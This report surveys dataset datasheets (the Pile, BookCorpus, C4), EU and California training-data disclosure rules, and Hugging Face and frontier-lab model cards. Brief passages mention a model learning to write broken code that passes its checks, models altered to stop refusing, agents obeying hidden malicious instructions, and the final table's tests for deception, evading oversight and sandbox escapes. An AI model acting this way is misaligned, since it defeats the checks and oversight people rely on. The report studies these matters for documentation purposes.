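EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the Pile on January 1, 2021 as free training data for large language models. It contains 211,043,181 documents from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. A year later, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) worked through the datasheet questions in *Datasheet for the Pile*, often answering separately for each source. Biderman and Gao had helped build the Pile, so they knew how and why the group had chosen its contents.

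"Datasheet for the Pile" is most useful on where the text came from. It gives the size of every source and explains how the group cut some of them down, for example by taking 95 GiB of computer code from a pool of 600 GiB. It also reports gaps inherited from other people, including how the film subtitles and court opinions were collected. Books3 consists of 196,640 books from a private file-sharing site, and its creator has not fully disclosed how he made it. Biderman and colleagues write that almost all of Books3 is under copyright, and that they believe American law permits its use.

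They know much less about what the documents contain. They call it "impractical" to search every text to check that it is what it purports to be. Asked whether the data might be offensive, they answer "probably" for 20 of the 22 sources. They expect the Pile to include sensitive information, such as people's health or religion, but do not know how much. For every source, they have "no idea" how well the sample represents the larger body of text it came from.

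Other answers are unfinished or wrong, and the size of the Pile doesn't excuse them, because a careful editor could have caught the errors without opening the dataset. The datasheet has the placeholder "[date]" in two places where a collection date should be. Biderman and colleagues write that the group collected everything by September 1, 2020, but the posts from one discussion site run to about September 20. They answer "Not applicable" to the question of whether a reader could identify individuals. Yet they explain elsewhere that the transcripts of European Parliament debates keep each speaker's name, and the Pile also contains more than 500,000 Enron emails.

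### BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built BookCorpus in about 2014 to train a system that matched scenes in films with passages in books. Other developers later used it to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT and early versions of OpenAI's GPT. Its makers had documented it with one short paragraph and six statistics.

When Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, set out to write the missing datasheet for BookCorpus, the dataset's creators had stopped distributing it. Bandy and Vincent obtained a copy through a security flaw in the creators' website and reported the flaw. For comparison, they also collected details of 411,826 books listed on Smashwords, the self-publishing site that all the books in BookCorpus came from.

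BookCorpus's makers had reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent looked for repeated file names, used a standard program to compare the files, and found only 7,185 different books, some of them present five times. Another 98 files were empty. The makers had meant to include only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, so part of the text was probably missing from many of them. Romance made up 26% of BookCorpus but 16% of the books on Smashwords.

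One sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy appeared 788 times in the data. Bandy and Vincent therefore answer no to the consent question, since authors who gave away a book to readers had not agreed to its use as training data. They answer "likely yes" on whether the data identify people, because many authors had printed a personal email address.

In their BookCorpus datasheet, Bandy and Vincent left the question about unsuitable tasks to future work and advised caution with any task. They could not discover who had collected the books, exactly when, or how the makers had cleaned the text. They were also unsure whether their copy was the one used to train BERT, so some of their findings may not apply to that model.

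### C4

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers published the programs needed to recreate it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released a downloadable copy and examined it mostly with software. They documented where the text came from, what it contained and what the makers' filters had removed. They did not follow the datasheet format, because questions such as who wrote the text are hard to apply to web pages.

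Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these documents were probably machine translations. C4 also included about 34 million words and punctuation marks from American military websites. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51% were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, despite its tens of millions of English speakers.

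Dodge and colleagues then searched C4 for exact copies of items from popular language tests. In one summarization test, 25% of the reference answers appeared in C4, so a model trained on C4 could do well by reproducing text it had seen. In a reading test based on Wikipedia, 54% of the sentences appeared, though without the answers. This overlap also makes model cards less reliable, because the test scores they report may overstate how well the model handles new material.

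The most important finding was what C4's filter for offensive text had removed. The filter deleted every page containing any word from a list originally drawn up to keep a search engine from suggesting rude searches. C4's makers disclosed that they had used the list but not what it removed. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without the filter and found that it had cut about 30 million pages and a fifth of the text. They grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. The rest included pages about medicine, science, law and politics.

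The filter also removed text in some dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each page's dialect and found that the filter had deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on Twitter posts, so the exact rates for web pages are uncertain, but the differences are large. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages.

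### Three questions without good answers

Datasheet questions about consent, identifiable people and unsuitable tasks gave all these researchers trouble:

| Question | The Pile | BookCorpus | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people concerned consent? | Varies by source; nobody notified them | No | Not addressed |
| Can a reader identify individuals? | "Not applicable" | Probably, from authors' email addresses | Personal data likely; amount not measured |
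| Which tasks is the data unsuitable for? | Question left out | Left to future work | No list; a warning about tests whose items appear in the data |

The size of these datasets explains only some of the gaps in their documentation. Nobody asked the millions of people who wrote the web pages for consent, and a developer can report that without reading the pages. Software can search text at this scale for email addresses and telephone numbers, so a developer could at least report a minimum amount of personal data.

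The question about unsuitable tasks is harder to answer. Biderman and colleagues suggest uses for each of the Pile's sources, from technical-support chatbots to the study of how English has changed, but they list no uses to avoid. A dataset for training general-purpose models can contribute to almost any task, so its makers face the same difficulty as a developer listing a model's uses. They are also further from the user, because the effect of the data depends on how somebody trains the model and what else goes into it.

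### Documentation debt

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published shortly before the studies of C4 and BookCorpus, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue for limiting the size of datasets. They observe that a large sample of the web is not a fair sample of humanity. For example, OpenAI found pages for GPT-2 through links on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men, according to a 2016 survey. Filters like the one applied to C4 can then remove even more of what minorities write. Models learn the resulting biases, and if nobody has documented the data, the people harmed cannot trace the cause or hold anyone responsible.

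Bender and colleagues say a developer has "documentation debt" when its datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They propose that developers budget for documentation when planning a dataset and collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document within that budget.

The obvious objection is that general-purpose models owe their abilities to scale. A hundred people reading full time for a year could get through about 3 billion words, which is 2% of C4. The filtered web pages used to train GPT-3 contained about 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If thorough documentation requires a human reader, the rule would have prevented GPT-3 and all the larger models since. Loss falls predictably as training grows, so a strict limit on data would have made models perform worse.

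Bender and colleagues questioned the benefits of scale, arguing that language models could score well on tests of understanding without understanding anything and that researchers might be wasting their effort. Progress since 2021 has made it very hard to maintain that larger models gained little except test scores, but the case for documentation does not depend on that claim. A more capable model can still be biased against some groups, and it reaches more people.

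The proposal is also more flexible than the objection assumes, because Bender and colleagues do not say that thorough documentation requires reading every page. Dodge and colleagues learned a great deal about C4 by using software and small samples. If such an audit is thorough enough, developers can keep their large datasets as long as they pay for the audit.

### How far software can replace readers

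Software found the duplicate books in BookCorpus and the patents in C4 far faster than people could have, but its counts are less reliable when they depend on judgement. Bandy and Vincent searched BookCorpus for words from the list that C4's makers had used and found 537,878 different sentences. The sample they read ranged from mild swearing to pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs, and a developer could not have learned this from the count alone.

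Bender and colleagues raise two objections to automated audits of models that also apply to audits of data. The measuring tools have faults, such as Perspective API's bias against sentences that mention minority groups. Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to check, and most start with categories from American discrimination law, which may miss the groups most at risk in other countries.

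Reading a random sample helps find common problems but not rare ones. If one document in a million contained somebody's medical records, the Pile would have about 211 such documents. For a 95% chance of finding even one, an auditor would need to read a random sample of about 3 million documents (3 / p, where p is the share of documents with the problem). At a minute each, that is 25 years' work for one person. Software can search the whole collection for medical records, but only if somebody has thought to look for them and can describe what they look like.

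Some facts about a dataset are not in its text. Bandy and Vincent could not have used a program to learn who had collected BookCorpus or how its makers had cleaned it. The makers could have written this down in an afternoon. The argument about documentation debt is strongest for facts like these, because a developer can count duplicates years later but may never recover its own reasons, methods or permissions.

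Audits by outsiders also require access to the data. Dodge and colleagues could study C4 because its makers had published the means to rebuild it, while Bandy and Vincent depended on an insecure website for BookCorpus. Companies that keep their training data secret prevent such audits, and lawmakers in Europe and California have responded by requiring them to publish summaries of the data.

### The European summary

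Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The form to fill in is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training and requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

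| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer collected | Names and behaviour of the collecting programs, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
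| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and which of its services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; some information about any others |

A newspaper can use the list of domain names to check whether a developer copied a large part of its website. A novelist whose book somebody uploaded to another site learns much less, because developers do not have to list individual works. Small companies may list fewer domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about unlisted domains.

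Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle box is 10,000 times the lower one. Developers do not have to say how much text came from each source, so a reader cannot tell whether a model learned mainly from scientific papers or from social media. The Commission explains that it had to protect trade secrets, and that the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not technically detailed.

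SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, has published a summary of the training data for its language model Bielik. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that the data focus on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages of Poland. This would help someone choosing a model for Polish public offices. But SpeakLeash refers readers to separate research papers for details of its public datasets.

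Bielik is also a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral. The Commission requires a developer that modifies a model to describe only the data it added, so even a conscientious summary can leave out most of the model's training data. Readers need Mistral's own summary for the rest, and Blankvoort and colleagues found none.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded Bielik and four other models on 242 points, scoring separately how clear and complete each document was ("transparency") and how easily people could find, understand and use it ("usefulness"):

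| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The scores measure how well developers filled in the form, not how much a reader learns. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, so it could leave most of the form blank without losing points. Microsoft had not labelled its document as the legal summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because it closely resembled one. In answer to one question about its data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

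Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2, 2026. It can now seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office made its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as security, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies. A request for information is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law.

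### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer obtained and cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

OpenAI's disclosure under this law gives little detail. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), it lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from other companies, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. OpenAI's voluntary 2020 model card for GPT-3 was more specific.

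Copyright lawsuits help explain the change because, as Orr points out, they give AI companies a reason to keep quiet about their data. Biderman and colleagues wrote openly that Books3 consisted almost entirely of copyrighted books, the kind of statement a company's lawyers would now try to prevent. A law that requires companies to disclose only general categories of data lets them comply without taking that legal risk.

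xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak against its will. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026. The law remains in force, but xAI was appealing as of late October.

### Reasons as well as contents

Orr does not think a longer list of contents would solve the problem. A list shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer included it, and those reasons determine whose writing is included and whose interests the developer protects. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy series of steps. Readers never learn that there were other options, so they have little basis for objecting. Orr gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run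 their own, but the public does not know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first.

The C4 filter supports this argument. C4's makers borrowed a word list designed for search suggestions, and their filter deleted 42% of the pages in African American English. Nobody could have learned either fact from a list of C4's websites. Someone who knew them in time could have argued for a different filter.

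The datasheet format already lets dataset creators explain their choices. In the Pile's datasheet, for example, Biderman and colleagues explain that they included books to help models handle long passages. The European form leaves out most of these explanations. Developers use it to describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but it excludes the choices they made to improve a model's abilities.

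The reasons behind a dataset are also harder to check than its contents. A company can describe its motives in flattering terms, and outsiders cannot easily disprove them. Dodge and colleagues showed the filter's effect by comparing the data before and after filtering, without having to ask the filter's makers what they intended. Rights holders mainly need to know whether a particular work is in the dataset. Orr's proposal would therefore work best as an addition to detailed lists, particularly if developers also had to report what each filter removed.

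### Data the questions did not foresee

Most datasheet questions are designed for data that people produced and somebody then collected. Developers now also train models on text that other models generated, on conversations with their users, and on tasks created for training.

The question of whether a dataset is a representative sample of a larger set makes little sense for synthetic text, because a model can produce as much as its developer wants. A reader would instead need to know which model wrote the text, what instructions it received and how the developer chose among the results. The Commission requires developers to disclose only the first of these, and only in part. The question of consent also becomes indirect, because people whose writing trained the model that produced the text may influence a model trained on that text, even if none of their words appear in it. Developers may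 not know how much synthetic text their datasets contain, as with the machine-translated patents in C4.

A company knows who its users are and can ask for their consent to train on their conversations, which nobody could do with the people who wrote millions of web pages. But a conversation may include private details about the user's family, colleagues or patients, who have not consented. Because of these details, a company also cannot publish the conversations for outsiders to audit, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. On the European form, developers state whether they trained on conversations with their models and which of their other services supplied data, but not how many users were involved or what choice those users had.

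The least familiar material comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer supplies the tasks and a scoring method, such as a program that checks whether code works. The model writes the attempts during training, so much of the text it learns from does not exist when training starts. The European form requires only a short description of human contributions to this process, under "other sources of data".

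A useful datasheet for such tasks would describe what earns a high score and whether a model can earn it without doing the task properly. A coding task might reward any program that passes a few checks, and a model could learn to write broken programs that pass them. The datasheet would also need to state how closely the tasks resemble published tests, because a search for copied sentences would not reveal that a developer had trained its model on thousands of new problems written in the style of a well-known exam.

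## Hugging Face: cards for open-weight models that other people modify

Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of models and model cards. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Each model has a repository (a folder of files) with the card as its front page. Hugging Face offers a template that follows the 2019 proposal, but developers can leave any section blank. The collection grew from 74,970 models in October 2022 to about 2.67 million in February 2026.

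Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of general-purpose models such as Meta's Llama. The platform is a test of whether developers fill in model cards voluntarily and whether the cards stay accurate when other people change the models.

### What developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined every model on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111, or 43%, had a card, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. About 74% of the cards covered training, 17% limitations and 15% evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% evaluation. Developers who reported test results tended to give averages over a whole test set rather than the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues had considered most important.

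Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to see whether fuller cards affect how much people use a model. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these models' weekly downloads with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the other 26 models rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group.

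Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But they uploaded the smaller batch only a week later, so its results cover the holiday too. Even a clear increase would have shown only that fuller cards attract users, not that they help users choose a suitable model.

A heading with nothing useful under it can mislead a keyword search. Some training tools automatically create a card from the Hugging Face template, with "More information needed" in place of content. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues removed such text before counting in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025). In June 2024 they found 456,545 projects that contained a usable model. Only 15.9% had any evaluation and 2.2% any account of risks or limitations. The rate for risks was much lower than Liang and colleagues had found, even after an adjustment for projects without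 cards. Removing the filler text probably explains part of the gap, but the platform had also grown more than ninefold. Individuals had contributed 88% of the usable projects.

Chakraborti and colleagues analyzed more closely 7,092 models of known size with public training data. The odds that a card described risks were about 2.5 times as high if the developer had reported an evaluation. The subject of the training data made no significant difference, so developers of medical or financial models were no more likely than others to describe risks.

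The researchers also looked at 789 language models from this group on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by average accuracy on six tests. Each increase of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in accuracy went with a 53% fall in the odds that the card described risks. Chakraborti and colleagues think that competing for a high rank may draw attention away from safety. Their data cannot prove this, and only about 69 of the 789 cards described risks at all. The result is still a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of careful documentation.

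The most popular models appear to have much better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-related fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a developer's list of prohibited uses. Within this group, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms in a card. The developer mattered far more. Meta and Google used many such terms, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models.

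*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) only appears to contradict this finding. Among 66,909 models, the most downloaded tenth had cards with a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. This study compared popular models with obscure ones, whereas all the models in the other study were extremely popular. It also measured length, and a long card may consist mainly of code examples and links. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate cards that explain a model's limits from cards that are merely long.

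### What keyword counts cannot show

Chae and colleagues searched for safety information using keywords, some of them very general. Their keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons include any word beginning with "capabilit", and those for information security include "capabilities" and "availability". The study therefore counts a developer who advertises a model's "coding capabilities" as discussing both weapons and information security. These were the two most common categories, found in 256 and 288 of the 500 models respectively, so the study probably overstates how many cards deal with safety.

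Keyword searches can also miss information because developers use different names for it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation they studied, including 97 for information about usage. They also graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they detailed, merely mentioned or omitted each topic. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test scores. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially.

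| Study | Sample | Date | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models | June 2024 | Risks or limitations, excluding filler text | 2.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | 2025 | Anything on safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | January 2026 | Safety-related fields | 75.2% |

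The samples and definitions differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The figures depend heavily on which models researchers choose and how much text they require before counting a model as documented.

Even a perfect keyword count would not establish that a card is accurate. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" and a table of its refusal rates under attack both count as safety information, but a deployer can do very little with the warning. Keyword counts also don't separate sentences about the model on the page from sentences about an earlier model whose card the developer copied.

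### Why developers leave things out

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe about how they decide what to write in their documentation. All had published generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, a platform for sharing software, and most had fine-tuned existing models. The researchers conclude that uncertainty now shapes documentation more than practical obstacles do, and they distinguish three kinds of uncertainty.

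They call uncertainty about what to document "normative and epistemic". Developers doubted whether the customs of responsible AI applied to informal open-source projects, and whether some properties could be measured at all. One developer was willing to report reliability because good measures of it existed, but considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" because people in different cultures judge them differently. Another had documented ethical issues at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations.

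Methodological uncertainty concerns how to test a model and report the results. The developer of a storytelling model could not find a good benchmark for stories. He compared the model's outputs by eye and left standard test scores off the card, since skill at mathematics would be irrelevant to his users. Unlike the developers of the smile detector, he had no right answers to score the outputs against. His difficulty did not come from an open-ended list of uses, because he knew exactly what his model was for.

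The third kind, which Tang and colleagues call "ecosystemic", is uncertainty about who should do the work. One developer accepted that his model might treat men and women differently but did not report it, because the training dataset was public and somebody else might already be checking. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card.

Earlier interview studies, mostly of companies with narrow models, found that developers generally knew what to document but lacked time, clear instructions or support from managers. Better incentives could help with that, because somebody had the information or could get it. Tang and colleagues argue that incentives are not enough when developers don't know whether a property can be measured, which test to use, or who should run it.

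This argument fits the storytelling model well, but the interviews also contain many examples of poor incentives. One startup developer believed that tests for bias and false statements existed, but his company had decided to work on efficiency first. Another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Others withheld details of their training data because of copyright or competitors. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers can measure toxicity across cultures, so "too hard" sometimes meant only that a developer did not know how. Developers who had help from their company's ethics team published measurements of bias and the results of deliberate attacks on the model. Both inability and unwillingness occur in the interviews, but 17 volunteers are too few to show which is more common.

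### How a copied card becomes false

When people modify a model, its card can become false even if the original developer did everything right. Take an invented example:

1. A company tests its general-purpose model and reports on the card that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests.
2. A second developer downloads the model and fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations. This training changes the parameters that the refusals depend on.
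3. The second developer uploads the new model with a copy of the company's card and an extra paragraph about customer service.
4. A third developer sees the 95% figure and builds a product on the new model, although nobody has measured how often this version refuses.

Parts of the copied card remain true. The new model usually has the same architecture, and the description of the original training data is correct but incomplete. The test results, however, come from a model with different parameters.

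*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that open models became less safe even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers. Safety scores also varied when the researchers repeated their measurements, so a single new test may not give a reliable score to replace the original model's. However, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which customers modify through the company's own service, were safer on average than the original. OpenAI's logs recorded a safety evaluation during fine-tuning, but a downloaded model gets no such check unless the person fine-tuning it runs one.

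Some developers weaken safeguards on purpose. The modified models studied in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) include some trained on harmful material or altered to stop refusing requests. If such a model carries its parent's card, the safety section may describe the opposite of how the model behaves.

A model's origins are harder to see after distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start with the parameters of one company's model and learn its style of refusing requests from another company's model. The card for the model it started from will not mention the teacher. The teacher's card is not a reliable guide to the student either, because the student has learned from only a sample of the teacher's answers and may imitate them imperfectly. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" because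 users cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from.

Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Merging requires no further training, so the developer may have no new dataset to describe. But the developers of the original models haven't tested the merged one, and combining the original models' cards would attribute results to it that it never produced.

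These changes can accumulate. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been modified at least twice. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models. They found that modified models tend to have shorter cards than their parents, with more template text and automatically generated text, even though they have more history to document.

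In principle, the 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues already deals with this problem by asking for a new card with every release. But an accurate new card requires new tests, and many of the people who would have to run them are individuals without a safety team.

### Recording a model's ancestry

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models. Developers would name the exact base model, describe any merging, and list other models that supplied training examples or graded the model's answers. They would also explain how they trained the model to behave safely and report how it responded to harmful requests made directly, in disguise, through role-play and by gradual escalation over a conversation. Anyone who modified the model would have to add their changes to the record of its origins and repeat the safety tests. They could refer to the parent model's card but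 not copy it word for word.

The record of ancestry is the most practical part of this proposal. Developers nearly always know which model they started with, and they can write it down without predicting how anyone will use the result. Hugging Face could also copy the information automatically from the parent model to the modified version. Chae and colleagues suggest digitally signing cards so that readers can detect later changes.

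However, a model's ancestry is a weak guide to its behaviour. A deployer who learns that a model descends from a well-tested parent knows which tests to repeat, but not whether fine-tuning has changed the results. Chae and colleagues' template prioritises provenance and makes benchmark scores optional. That is reasonable for a hobbyist who cannot afford extensive testing, but would be a poor rule for someone choosing a model for a hospital. A developer who distilled another company's model without permission would also have a reason to leave the teacher model off the card.

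The safety card is also very long, with well over a hundred boxes and blanks. Chae and colleagues accept that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform consumers, but they expect developers to be more capable readers. Interviews by Tang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. One developer complained that existing cards already took too long to read, and another found that users skipped the documentation and asked him questions on the chat service Discord. A short record of the model's ancestry at the top of the page would probably reach more of these people than a complete safety card.

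Developers would mostly be free to ignore the template, since the laws that require safety disclosures apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

### Use policies and licences

An acceptable use policy is easier to write than a list of suitable uses, because the developer only has to name the uses it wants to forbid. The policy for Llama 4 forbids illegal, harmful and deceptive uses. OpenAI could enforce its rules for GPT-3 by cutting off a customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with their copies, so it depends much more on the law to enforce its policy.

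The law may do little to enforce limits on how people use these models. Of the 500 most downloaded models, 61% have permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy, which the model cards do not mention. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and does not require users to accept any terms. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link, unless users had proper notice of them.

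Chae and colleagues would solve this by rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. The use policy would become part of the licence, and the model card would replace the copyright notice. The second change could be more valuable for documentation. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes software to keep its notices, so under the revised licence anyone who redistributed a model would presumably have to include its card.

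There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers model parameters, which have no obvious human author, so the legal basis of the licence is uncertain. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, a leading one, rules out licences that exclude fields of use, and some developers would refuse to give up the open-source label. One developer interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted an MIT-style licence so that he would have no responsibility for what others did with his model.

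*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences with use policies are replacing open-use licences by share of downloads, but Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive as people modify models. Both can be true if restrictions are spreading among the most downloaded models while people who modify models drop those restrictions. Dropping them may be a breach if the parent model's licence requires them to carry over, but somebody would have to notice and object.

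Even an enforceable policy would leave most deployers' questions unanswered. A hospital that follows every rule in the Llama policy still has to find out whether the model summarizes patient records accurately.

### Cards written by language models

Language models could write cards for developers who will not. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the papers and technical files for 48 popular models and had it draft a card for each. They judged 26 of the drafts (54%) entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section or subsection. The drafts matched human-written cards less closely on caveats and recommendations, which require more judgement.

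The conditions were favourable because Toma and colleagues chose models that already had long cards and excluded modified models. They excluded modified models because the cards for those models often extend the base model's card. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work for the models that most need new documentation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, ran a larger test with 2,541 models and datasets. Ten language models wrote cards from research papers alone. On average, they filled in more than 70% of the expected fields on topics such as model details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations and maintenance. Zhang and colleagues found that the main difficulty was a lack of information in the sources. Language models also produced the reference cards used for scoring, although human raters checked a sample of 100.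 Zhang and colleagues recommend treating automatic cards as drafts for people to review. Newer language models may find more of what a paper contains, but they cannot supply results for tests that the developers did not run.

Gebru and colleagues want the questions in a datasheet to make creators think while they can still change their plans, so even an accurate, automatically generated datasheet would not satisfy them. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. A developer who has to explain in advance how they will check the model's refusals may decide to keep some safety examples in the training data.

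Experience on Hugging Face supports this view only in part. The team that pasted one disclaimer into every card did so without a language model, and probably without much reflection. Automation has also helped document facts that need no reflection. In 2022, training tools appear to have written 85% of the sections on environmental impact, which Liang and colleagues welcomed because it makes people more aware of that impact. But AutoTrain, one of these tools, also produced cards with filler text in place of information about risks.

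Software should therefore record the base model, datasets, training settings and licence, while developers write about intended uses, limits and anything they did not test. For a modified model, the most useful step to automate would be rerunning the parent model's safety tests, so that the developer has accurate safety results for the new version to put on the card.

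## System cards in 2026: what hundreds of pages disclose

Many developers on Hugging Face leave their model cards half empty, but some of the companies with the most capable models publish book-length system cards. Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the card Anthropic released with two models in June 2026 was 319 pages long. Anthropic published two more system cards in September and another for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

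Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A description of the trained model alone would be the same for both, but their answers to users differ because of the safeguards, so Anthropic documents the whole system.

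### The parts of the card

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the November card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card follows the same order as the one for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those versions came out on September 1 and has about 210 pages. For each part of the September card, the table gives the page count and one result from either card. The result on sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run a model, comes from Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

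| Part | Pages | What the tests are for | A result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | 31 | Whether the model could help make biological or chemical weapons, or automate AI research | 5.2: 13 of 16 people in one exercise said they could not have finished in time without the model |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | How well the model finds and exploits software flaws, and whether its safeguards hold | 5.1: stronger overall than any model Anthropic had released |
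| Safeguards | 18 | How the model answers harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects; child safety, mental health and bias | 5.1: bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models |
| Agents | 13 | Whether a model working on a computer helps criminals or obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads | 5.1: Anthropic's most robust model on one outside test of hidden instructions |
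| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model deceives people, ignores limits or evades oversight | 5.2: fewer escapes from sandboxes |
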